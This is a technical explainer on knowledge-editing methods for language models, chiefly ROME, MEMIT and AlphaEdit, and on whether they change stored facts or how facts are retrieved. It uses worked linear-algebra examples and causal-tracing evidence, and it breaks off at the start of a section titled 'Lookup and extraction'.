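# Whether knowledge editing can change stored facts without changing retrieval

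## What it means to store a fact and to retrieve it

Knowledge editing is a family of techniques for changing what a language model answers about a chosen fact while leaving its other answers alone. People use it to correct an error or update an answer without retraining the model. Some methods keep the new information outside the network, while others change the network's weights. The two best-known methods that change weights are ROME and MEMIT. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes ROME as installing one association with a small change to a single layer's weights, and MEMIT as distributing related changes across several layers.

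Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, discovered, radium). An edit keeps the subject and the relation and swaps the object. In the notation of *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark for edited models, an edit is (s, r, o → o\*), so an editor who wants the model to credit Curie with neon makes the edit (Marie Curie, discovered, radium → neon). Radium is the old object and neon the new one. (Curie also discovered polonium, which the example ignores.)

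Suppose that after the edit, the model completes "The element that Marie Curie discovered is" with "neon". The edit may have replaced the information that linked Curie to radium, or it may have left that information in place and changed how the model gets from the prompt to an answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT do the latter, hijacking the model's attention mechanism to suppress retrieval of the old fact while leaving the stored knowledge in place. Whether that is right depends partly on experiments and partly on what "store" and "retrieve" can mean in a network that has no separate memory.

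### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a position in the sequence. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each position, which the layers update in turn, is called the residual stream. As Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so earlier contributions stay in the sum.

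A standard layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP layer (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, as

h′ℓ = hℓ₋₁ + Attnℓ(hℓ₋₁)

hℓ = h′ℓ + MLPℓ(h′ℓ)

where h is the residual stream. Unrolled over all layers, the final vector is the original token vector plus everything that every attention head and MLP layer has added.

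Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores that position and the ones before it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. In the Curie prompt, the last position holds the word "is" and has no information about Curie until a head copies some from the position of her name. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors and σ is a simple non-linear function. Researchers who edit facts often treat such a matrix as a memory, in which the input vector is a key and the output vector is the value returned for it. (The "keys" and "values" in attention heads are different vectors.) Barez and colleagues describe the division of labour as a tendency, with attention mainly routing information and MLP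 layers often supplying facts.

The matrices are weights, which training sets and which then stay the same for every prompt. The vectors are activations, which the model computes for each prompt. Methods such as ROME change the weights, which changes the activations. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into output probabilities. A successful edit makes "neon" more probable than "radium".

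### Storage and retrieval

The prompt about Curie does not contain the word "radium", so the weights must supply the link. Storage means the weights that supply the information linking a subject to an object. Retrieval means the computation that finds this information from a prompt and turns it into an answer. *Memory in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), makes a similar distinction. It defines memory as a persistent state that the model can later address, and records where the state is held separately from how the model accesses it.

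Storage and retrieval are easier to distinguish in theory than in a network. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, point out that nobody has defined "retrieval" well. It could be a gradual build-up over many layers, or the moment at which the vector for a subject first contains enough to produce the right answer. They looked for a set of layers whose processing of the subject is enough for the model to answer, but no longer suffices if any layer is removed. They allow that a layer in such a set may draw part of the answer out of the weights, prepare the subject's vector so that a later layer can do so, or convert the result into a form that the rest of the network can use. Only the first of these jobs clearly involves storage.

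*A Philosophy of Model Editing*, published in ICLR Blogposts, raises a more radical objection, that in a neural network "a fact is not stored; it is enacted". On this view, the answer "radium" is where a path through the network ends, and there is no record for an editor to replace. This is a strong objection to picturing the network as a filing cabinet, but a weaker one to the definition above, which requires only that some weights carry the link, however many there are and whatever else they do. Experiments can investigate whether all the weights carry every link and also do all the retrieval. If they do, the distinction between storage and retrieval would no longer be useful.

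Behavioural tests can also separate storage from retrieval, without examining the model's internals. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in its original setting. The model sees a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the object, or the same passage with its last sentence turned into a question, and more than half of its gradable answers must be correct on at least one of the two tasks. To count as knowing the fact, the model must pass four further questions without the passage, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of 2,150 facts, yet failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent unless they could reason at length before answering. At least by this behavioural definition, storage without dependable retrieval is therefore common in unedited models.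 The test cannot identify which weights hold the fact, but one could use it on an edited model by supplying the old passage about Curie and checking whether the model answers "radium".

### Three readings of "without changing retrieval"

The claim that an edit changes a stored fact without changing retrieval can mean at least three things, and papers do not always specify which.

(a) The weights that do the reading keep their old values.

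(b) The model reads the edited fact along the same path, and in the same way, as it read the old one.

(c) The model still retrieves other facts as it did before.

Keeping the reading weights fixed is easy. A method that rewrites only MLP weights leaves every attention head's weights exactly as they were, and if attention does the reading, the condition holds by construction. (If some of the rewritten MLP weights also help with reading, it fails, and here the vagueness of "retrieval" starts to matter.)

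But fixed reading weights do not guarantee an unchanged path, because what a head does also depends on the activations that reach it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) writes a head's attention pattern as softmax(xᵀW_QᵀW_K x), where x stands for the vectors the head receives and W_Q and W_K are its weights. The pattern can therefore change when x changes, even if both matrices stay the same. An edit to an early MLP layer changes the vector at Curie's name, and so changes what every later head receives from that position. Heads that used to ignore the name may now attend to it strongly, and heads that used to carry the answer may stop doing so. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) reports that after successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers carries most of the shift towards the new object. This finding alone is compatible with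 an unchanged path, since the same heads might now carry "neon" instead of "radium". To tell whether the path has changed, one has to compare which heads contribute, and how much, for the edited fact and for a fact the model learned in training.

Keeping the reading weights fixed also doesn't protect other facts. The model uses the same MLP matrix W for every prompt, so adding a change ΔW shifts the output for any key k by ΔW k. In the simplest case, ΔW = uvᵀ, where u is the direction the edit writes and v determines which keys trigger it. The output for another fact's key k′ then shifts by u(vᵀk′), which is zero only if k′ is at right angles to v. The keys for Marie Curie and Pierre Curie are probably not at right angles, so editing a fact about one may change the output for the other.

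Readings (b) and (c) are also independent of each other. An edit could add a separate path that only the Curie question activates, completely changing how the model retrieves this fact but leaving all other facts alone. Or it could use the ordinary path and still alter the model's answers about Pierre Curie, because the two facts share weights.

### Why behaviour on one prompt cannot settle it

Two edited models could both complete the test prompt with "neon" for different reasons. In one, the link from Curie to radium has been replaced by a link to neon. In the other, the old link is intact, but a late component adds a large score for "neon" whenever "Curie" and "discovered" occur together. Calderon and colleagues make the same point about ordinary errors, noting that accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a missing fact from an inaccessible one. The difference shows only when the prompt is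 reworded or the context puts pressure on the answer. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes that edited facts often fail to generalise or revert to the model's former answer under interference.

More prompts help, but even a complete record of a model's behaviour may fall short. A toy model makes this plain. Let

output = R S x

where x is a vector that marks the scientist in question, S is a matrix that turns x into an internal code, and R is a matrix that turns the code into a score for each element. S stores and R reads. Now take any invertible matrix A. Since A⁻¹A cancels,

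(R A⁻¹)(A S) x = R S x

for every x. The pair (R A⁻¹, A S) stores different codes and reads them differently, and no question put to the model can tell it from the original pair. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied exactly this freedom in two-layer linear networks. Among networks that fit their training data equally well, the internal codes could be almost anything; for one task they picked a solution whose codes, when plotted, draw an elephant. Extra assumptions narrow the choice. If the weights are as small as the task permits, for example, the codes are unique up to rotations and reflections.

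The same trouble affects edits. Say the toy model covers Marie Curie (radium) and William Ramsay (neon), each with its own internal code, and that Curie's answer should become neon. An editor can rewrite S so that Curie gets Ramsay's code, or leave S alone and rewrite R so that Curie's code produces "neon". With two scientists, the results are identical on every input. Add Pierre Curie, who shares the code for radium, and they separate:

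| Question about | Before the edit | After rewriting S for Marie Curie | After rewriting R for the radium code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | radium | neon | neon |
| Pierre Curie | radium | radium | neon |
| William Ramsay | neon | neon | neon |

Behaviour can therefore help distinguish a change in storage from a change in retrieval, provided that several facts depend on the same reader. This inference assumes that the facts also share a code. If Pierre Curie had had his own code, rewriting R for Marie's code would not have affected the fact about him, and behaviour could not have distinguished the two kinds of change.

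Anyone with access to a real model's weights can see which numbers an edit changed, but it is unclear which of those numbers count as storage. In a chain of four matrices, storage could end after the first, second or third. A change to the second matrix is a change to retrieval if storage ends after the first, and a change to storage otherwise. In a purely linear model, one can also change the basis between matrices without changing the model's behaviour. A transformer's non-linear functions rule out most such changes, but not all. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model's behaviour stays the same.

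Intervening on a network's internals may not identify a single correct division between storage and retrieval. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of method on networks small enough to check every candidate. In a network that computes "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), many sub-networks reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Two different algorithms also got perfect scores on the standard causal test, each at several locations. These are tiny networks computing logical functions, and a language model that processes thousands of facts through shared parts may be more constrained. Still, a successful intervention shows that a division into storage and retrieval works for that purpose, not that it is the only one that would.

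A model can also be designed to keep storage separate from retrieval. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer around an MLP layer built to store a set of facts, then swapped that layer for another storing different facts. With no further training, the model gave the new facts accurately, and its prediction loss on other tokens rose by about 3 per cent. The swap came close to changing only what was stored.

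### What a pure change of storage would predict

For an ordinary model, the practical course is to ask what would follow if an edit had changed storage and nothing else.

1. The old object is gone. No rewording, context or adjustment of activations makes the model produce "radium" from a surviving link to Curie.
2. Every route to the fact gives the new object. The model answers "neon" however one phrases the question, and gives "Ne" as the chemical symbol of the element Curie discovered.
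3. Unrelated facts do not move. Curie's birthplace and Pierre Curie's discoveries come out as before.

Each prediction needs a fair comparison. A model might arrive at "radium" again by reasoning from Curie's other work, even if no copy of the original link survives. Calderon and colleagues exclude extended reasoning from their test of encoding for this reason. A model that cannot answer "Who discovered neon?" with "Marie Curie" may have an ordinary weakness, since the same study found that unedited models have trouble with reversed questions about facts they have encoded. An edited fact should therefore be compared with facts the model learned in training, not held to perfect consistency.

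A harder problem arises if the model stores the fact in more than one location. Hochman and colleagues found an alternative set of layers that could supply the answer for most of the facts they examined. Suppose two locations each add 3 points to the score for "radium". Replacing one of them with 3 points for "neon" produces a tie, so the edit must write more than 3 points to outweigh the remaining copy. This edit changes what is stored at the first location but only overrides what is stored at the second. The old object can then return even though the edit replaced the copy it found, and a question that draws only on the second location will still get "radium". Rewriting both locations would remove the conflict, but it would change more weights that other facts may use.

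## How locate-and-edit methods compute a weight change

A model may hold a fact in more than one place, so an editor has to decide which weights to change and what to change them to. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the best-known locate-and-edit methods, all change the second matrix of one or more MLP layers. We write this matrix, W₂ in the previous section, as W from here on. The three methods are based on the same theory of what W does and share most of the arithmetic that follows from it.

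### The MLP matrix as an associative memory

The theory goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), where "feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer. An MLP layer turns its input into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long as the residual stream, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It then multiplies each number by the corresponding column of W and adds up the results. One can therefore treat each number as a memory cell, which is large when the input matches some pattern and then contributes its column to the output. This description only restates the layer's formula. The empirical conjecture was that each cell's key matches a pattern in the text and its value represents the tokens likely to come next.

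Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME, kept the idea of a memory but changed the unit. For them a key is the whole list of numbers, k, and its value is the whole output, Wk. This is a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. The simplest way to build one is to add together one matrix for each pair of key and value:

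W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Multiplying W by k₁ gives v₁(k₁ᵀk₁) + v₂(k₂ᵀk₁) + …, which equals v₁ if all the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other. If the keys are not at right angles, the output also contains a little of the other values, which is called interference.

A layer in a language model meets far more keys than it has dimensions, so W cannot return an arbitrary value for each of them. Meng and colleagues assume that training has left W at the best compromise. With the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V, that means W minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Such a W satisfies the normal equation

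WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

Language models are trained to predict the next token, not on this objective, but the derivation does not depend on how the model was trained. If V is defined as the layer's current outputs, then V = WK and the equation holds automatically. The rest of the derivation shows how to change one output of a matrix while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible. This works whether or not the matrix stores facts, so the algebra is not evidence that facts are stored in MLP layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) relies on the method's generality. It notes that any linear map can serve as an associative memory, and tries ROME on several different matrices in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

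### ROME: one fact in one layer

An editor using ROME first chooses a layer. Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL using causal tracing, which restores single activations in a corrupted run, and they used the same layer for every fact. Later researchers often skip the tracing. In *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) note that papers generally reuse the layer ranges that earlier work established for a model. They edit layers 4 to 8 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The procedure does not check whether a particular fact, such as the link between Curie and radium, lies in the chosen layers.

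The editor next finds the key, k\*. It runs the model on short texts that end in "Marie Curie" and records the input to W at the last token of the name. This input varies with the preceding words, so ROME averages it over a set of random prefixes. The ROME paper gives the number of prefixes as 50 in the main text but 20, of five or ten tokens each, in the appendix. Without prefixes, the method's overall score on the paper's own benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

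ROME then needs a value, v\*, that will make the model say "neon". It does not look for an existing representation of neon to copy. Instead it runs the prompt "The element that Marie Curie discovered is" and replaces the MLP layer's output at the end of her name with a trial vector z. Gradient descent adjusts z to reduce

L(z) = −log P(neon | prompt, z) + KL

where the first term is an average over random prefixes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the model's predictions after "Marie Curie is a", with z in place, to its original predictions, so that she does not turn into a chemical company. The search takes at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss reaches 0.05. If the KL term is zero, that means a probability of about 95 per cent for "neon". Up to this point, no weight has changed.

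The last step is to rewrite W so that it returns v\* for k\*, with the least total disturbance to everything else:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k\* = v\*

This is a standard problem, which one solves with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ. At the minimum,

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the normal equation for the old W, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Since C is symmetric and has an inverse (by assumption),

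W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Putting this back into the constraint gives

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over all keys, so it measures how strongly the keys tend to point in each direction. It is their uncentred covariance, up to a scale factor. Multiplying C by a constant does not alter ROME's weight change. Since no one has a list of the keys that matter, Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, which included ordinary words as well as names.

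The result has the same form as the simple edit uvᵀ in the previous section. It is ΔW = rgᵀ, with

r = v\* − Wk\*

g = C⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here r is the change that the edit makes to the matrix's output for Curie's key. For any other key k, the output changes by gᵀk times r, so the edit can only add a multiple of r to the old output for any prompt.

### Leakage in two dimensions

Suppose keys have just two entries, with k₁ = (1, 0) for Marie Curie and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for Pierre Curie. Both keys have length one. The edit should change Marie's answer without changing Pierre's.

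If C is the identity matrix, g = k₁. Then gᵀk₂ = 0.6, so Pierre also gets 60 per cent of the change. If g = (1, −0.75) instead, Marie still gets the whole change, since gᵀk₁ = 1, but Pierre gets none of it, since gᵀk₂ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. This g has length √(1 + 0.5625) = 1.25, so the weight change is 1.25 times as large as before.

ROME's formula gives this second direction without further help if C comes from exactly these two keys. In that case

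C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

with a semicolon between the rows, and C⁻¹k₁ works out as (1, −0.75). The trouble starts with a third person, whose key is k₃ = (0.6, −0.8).

| Update direction g | Change for k₁ | Leak to k₂ | Leak to k₃ | Size of weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100% | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| (1, −0.75) | 100% | 0% | 120% | 1.25 |

Protecting Pierre has doubled the damage to the third person. If C includes all three keys, the formula goes back to (1, 0), and 60 per cent of the change reaches both Pierre and the third person. The formula minimises the sum of the squared disturbances, so it doesn't guarantee protection for any individual fact. In a real model, C reflects the keys that are common in Wikipedia text, so a fact whose key uses directions that are rare in that text gets little protection.

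An edit should carry over to other names for the same subject, and the leak also measures how well it does. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, call the quantity kᵀC⁻¹k\* the whitened similarity of two keys. It should be high whenever k comes from the edited subject, however the text refers to it, and close to zero otherwise. They measured it in LLaMA-2 for 100 facts, with ten rephrasings of each subject (such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia"). On a scale where the original key scores 1, rephrased names generally scored below 0.4, and some were no closer than random keys. Adding a long unrelated passage left the similarity between 0.2 and 0.9. Some keys that should have been separate overlapped, including those for Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant. So the key that ROME writes to depends partly on the exact tokens and their context, and partly on traits the subject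 shares with others, such as being a basketball player.

### MEMIT: many facts across several layers

ROME inserts one pair at a time, and later insertions disturb earlier ones. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) edited 10,000 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Before editing, the model answered 26.4 per cent of questions about these facts as intended. It answered 21.0 per cent as intended after ROME had inserted the facts one by one, and 96.7 per cent when MEMIT was used instead.

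MEMIT places the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and solves for all the facts in one step. Let R hold the changes wanted at those keys, one column for each fact. The update for a single layer is

ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. This time the scale does matter. Raising λ gives more weight to existing associations and less to new ones, and a typical value is 15,000. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, both methods balance preservation against memorisation, but ROME imposes the new value as an exact constraint whereas MEMIT only minimises the error. One can see the difference in the two-dimensional example. If C₀ is the identity matrix and Marie Curie is the only edit, a MEMIT update delivers half of the change to her key and leaks 30 per cent to Pierre's. The ratio is the same as in the first row of the table,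 but the edit itself now falls short.

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first searches for a vector δ that, when added to the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 8, makes the rest of the model output the new object. It then edits the layers in order, recomputing the activations after each one. It writes one sixth of the required change into layer 3, one fifth of what remains into layer 4, a quarter of what then remains into layer 5, and so on, until layer 8 gets all that is left. If every edit produced exactly the intended change, each layer would add one sixth of δ. Because MEMIT recomputes what remains each time, later layers can make up part of any shortfall.

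The changes can be large. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), which used MEMIT as a baseline, lists a maximum length for δ of 0.75 times the length of the original vector for GPT-J and 0.9 times for LLaMA. An optimiser that reaches this limit adds a component to the residual stream that is almost as long as the original vector.

MEMIT divides one overall correction into roughly equal parts across six layers. It doesn't measure how much each layer contributed to "radium" or remove those contributions individually, so a layer that supplied most of the old answer gets about the same share of the correction as a layer that supplied none. Editing six layers therefore doesn't necessarily make MEMIT better than ROME at changing a fact that the model stores redundantly.

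### AlphaEdit: keeping the change away from other keys

MEMIT balances damage to other keys against the success of the edit. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) is designed to avoid this trade-off by restricting the weight change to directions that the keys of preserved knowledge do not use. In principle, the change can then be as large as necessary without affecting that knowledge.

Let K₀ contain the keys to be preserved. In practice these come from 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia. AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are directions in the space of keys, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the preserved keys use it. It discards every direction with a sizeable eigenvalue and puts the rest into a matrix Û. The matrix P = ÛÛᵀ then projects onto what is left, called the null space. Because PK₀ = 0, any change of the form ΔP satisfies

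(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer's outputs for the preserved keys stay the same. The final update closely resembles MEMIT's:

ΔW = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method is also designed to preserve, and the identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large weight changes.

In the example with Marie and Pierre Curie, the only direction at right angles to k₂ is (0.8, −0.6). Projecting k₁ onto it gives (0.64, −0.48), which is again (1, −0.75) after rescaling. AlphaEdit therefore finds the direction with zero leakage. The penalty on size then shrinks the change to 39 per cent of what is required for Marie's key. If k₃ also belongs to the preserved knowledge, no direction remains, so P is zero and AlphaEdit can't make the edit.

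A real model is closer to this last case than the guarantee implies. With 100,000 keys and far fewer dimensions, the preserved keys will normally have at least a small component in every direction. Fang and colleagues note in a footnote that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so they count a direction as null if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate even for the keys in the sample. For other facts, it depends on how well the sample represents them.

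It also protects keys, which doesn't always protect answers. If a question about Pierre Curie mentions Marie, the model still computes her edited vector, and later attention heads can read from it, which may change the answer about Pierre.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of the original results for the same models and number of edits, but ran into another assumption. After 2,000 edits to Qwen2.5-3B, the new object was more probable than the old one for 99.8 per cent of the edited prompts. For Gemma-2-2B the figure was 45 per cent. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, so a change to W no longer produces a proportional change in the stream. Suresh and Hariharan suggest this as the cause, without having tested it separately. (Their summary of the earlier methods leaves out C and C₀, which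 gives the impression that ROME and MEMIT ignore existing knowledge. In the original formulas they do not.)

### How much a matrix can hold

Storage works better in many dimensions than in the two-dimensional example, which has room to protect only one other key. Two random keys of length one in d dimensions have an inner product of around 1/√d, so they are nearly at right angles when d is large. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a constructed network that works because its embedding vectors are nearly orthogonal, so multiplying the matrix by one of them gives the right value.

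Some interference remains, but it is often harmless. Suppose the n pairs summed at the start of this section have random keys and values, and we read the memory by picking the value that best matches the output. The right value scores about 1. For a wrong value, each stored pair adds a random term of size about 1/d, and because these terms partly cancel, their sum is only about √n/d. Mistakes should therefore be rare as long as n is well below d², the number of entries in the matrix. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) cites the precise condition, due to Nichani and colleagues, as d² ≫ n(log n)⁴. This condition describes how capacity grows with the size of the matrix. It can't be used to calculate how many facts a given matrix will hold, since the logarithmic factor already exceeds 2,000 for a thousand facts.

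*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani et al., 2024) extends the idea from single matrices to shallow transformers on an artificial recall task. By combining several associative memories, these networks store a number of facts roughly proportional to their parameter count, which is close to the best possible. This makes it plausible that a transformer could store facts this way, but it doesn't show that large language models do. Their keys are not random, as the overlap between the two basketball players' keys shows.

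Under this theory, a matrix that holds many more than d pairs has keys in every direction, so any edit disturbs some of the stored pairs. The facts survive because the reader can still pick the right answer despite the noise. The number of facts a matrix holds therefore depends on the reader as well as the matrix. A reader that needed each value to high precision would recover far fewer facts from the same weights.

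Suresh and Hariharan looked for such a limit by making up to 10,000 edits with AlphaEdit. After 5,000, all four models tested gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in only 48 or 49 per cent of cases, no better than chance. They suspect that the null space had filled up, but that would not easily explain why the figure for GPT-J was back to 98 per cent at 10,000 edits. They could not rule out an error in the evaluation.

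### Whether this edits storage alone

All three methods rewrite only MLP weights, and they leave the first matrix of each MLP layer, which forms the keys, unchanged. The attention weights also keep their old values. ROME changes the weights of only one layer.

ROME chooses the value v\* by scoring trial vectors only on the model's final output, after they have passed through all the later layers. A vector can score well by representing Curie as the discoverer of neon, in whatever form the model normally uses for discoverers. It can also score well by raising the score for "neon" directly, or by making later attention heads focus unusually strongly on her name. Any of these can bring the loss down to 0.05, and nothing in the formula favors the first. The value ROME writes into the store is therefore fitted to the particular later layers that read it.

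Yan and colleagues put part of this into an inequality. They simplify the model so that the edited layer reaches the output through a single attention layer, with value matrix W_V. Let w_old and w_new be the output vectors for "radium" and "neon". For the edit to succeed, they require

(w_new − w_old)ᵀW_V(v\* − v_old) > ε₁ + ε₂

where v_old is the previous value, ε₁ is the lead that "radium" had before the edit and ε₂ is the lead that "neon" should have afterwards. If radium led by 3 points and neon is to lead by 2.3 (about 90 per cent against 10), the change in value must contribute 5.3 points. The reader's own weights appear in the condition, so a v\* that works for one reader may fail with another. A real model has many layers and paths, and an edit can alter how much attention a position gets, which the inequality leaves out. That gives v\* more ways to succeed.

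Optimising a stored value through the later layers doesn't by itself make it artificial, since training also adjusts W by gradient descent through those layers and evaluates it only by the model's output. But training fits the vector at Curie's name to many sentences about her, while the later layers adapt to it. ROME fits v\* to one prompt with a few random prefixes, plus "Marie Curie is a", in at most 20 steps, while the later layers stay fixed. There is therefore less reason to expect v\* to resemble a learned value, though it may.

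A further difficulty is that the key represents the subject and hardly anything of the relation. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Curie" are the same in "Marie Curie discovered" and "Marie Curie was born in". W therefore receives the same key and returns the same v\* for both. Any update to W that changes the discovery at this position also changes the vector from which the model gets her birthplace. The birthplace survives only if v\* preserves enough of it and the later layers still select the right attribute. Since that selection is part of retrieval, the edit depends on retrieval to distinguish one relation from another.

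Fang and colleagues say that the key encodes both subject and relation, whereas both papers by Meng and colleagues, and *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), describe it as representing the subject. The way ROME computes k\* supports the second description, because averaging over random prefixes removes most of the information that earlier words might give about the relation. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) tried the same kind of update with keys for relations instead. Writing to the subject's key also makes an edit one-directional. The ROME paper notes that changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output when asked for Seattle's landmark, and that changing the latter requires a second edit.

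At the edited key, ROME replaces the old value completely, because the new output is Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) and the old value Wk\* cancels. At nearby keys, part of the old value can remain. Suppose a rephrased name has a key that used to return the same old value, and that it triggers 40 per cent of the change. The layer now returns a mixture of 60 per cent old value and 40 per cent v\*. Which object the model outputs depends on how strongly each part acts on the later layers, and a large v\* can determine the output even with the smaller share. Yan and colleagues conclude from their analysis that editing is additive, and that it counters the old knowledge with a new value while leaving it intact. This conclusion is fair for nearby keys but too strong for the edited key.

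None of this changes any second copy of the fact in another layer, and the loss that ROME minimises can be just as low whether or not such a copy exists.

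## Evidence from unedited models on where facts are stored and how they are read

ROME's formula would work on almost any matrix, so the reasons for applying it to MLP layers come from experiments on unedited models. Some researchers changed activations while a model answered a question and observed how the answer changed. Others blocked the movement of information between tokens, or searched for the individual neurons responsible for a fact. The results support a rough division of labour, in which MLP layers look up a subject's attributes and attention heads later extract the one needed to answer the question. Several findings don't fit this division, and some directly concern what an edit can replace.

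### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the internal vectors that matter most to a factual answer. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
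3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one clean vector h, at one layer and one position, and lets the computation continue from there.

Write P for the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, P\* for the corrupted run and P\*(h) for the restored run. Then

total effect = P − P\*

indirect effect of h = P\*(h) − P\*

If the noise lowers the probability from 90 to 10 per cent, and restoring h raises it to 50 per cent, the total effect is 80 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40, so restoring that one vector recovers half of the lost probability.

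Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the total effect averaged 18.6 points. Indirect effects were high in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where restoring the vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring only the MLP layers' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

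A high score means that the vector carries information the corrupted run lacks and can use, but that information may not be the answer. The noise hides the subject's identity, so a vector that encodes only "this is the Space Needle" could also help, because later layers could still look up the city. The residual stream is a running sum, so the vector at layer 15 contains the contributions of every earlier layer. Its score therefore can't show which layer added the important information, let alone which weights did.

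A variant of the experiment addresses the first of these problems. Meng and colleagues again restored a clean vector, but held the MLP outputs at that position fixed at their values from the corrupted run. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of it. The early vectors apparently needed MLP processing to have an effect, and the later ones had already been through it. Freezing the attention layers instead did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. This is better evidence for a lookup in the middle MLP layers than the original scores, because it distinguishes vectors that identify the subject from vectors that carry information about it.

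The variant is close to path patching, a family of experiments that change the signal along one route between components and leave the other routes unchanged. Ordinary patching, in contrast, replaces a component's output for everything downstream. Path patching can test whether an attention head gets its information about the Space Needle directly from a particular MLP layer or through a later one. Each route needs a separate test, and a deep network has a great many routes.

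Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall a subject's properties and add them up, and that attention in the higher layers copies the result to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well. (Whether a high tracing score marks a good place to edit is a separate matter.)

Later work found a less regular pattern. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) traced grammatical choices, such as whether a verb should be singular or plural, and could not distinguish an early site from a late one. Many traces of facts lacked the distinction too. Where facts are stored also seems to depend on the architecture. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLP layers are important for storing facts in GPT-type models,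 but factual associations in Qwen-type models are concentrated more in attention. The replication of AlphaEdit found that MLP-only methods can still edit a Qwen model, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was originally stored in the MLP layers.

### Lookup and extraction

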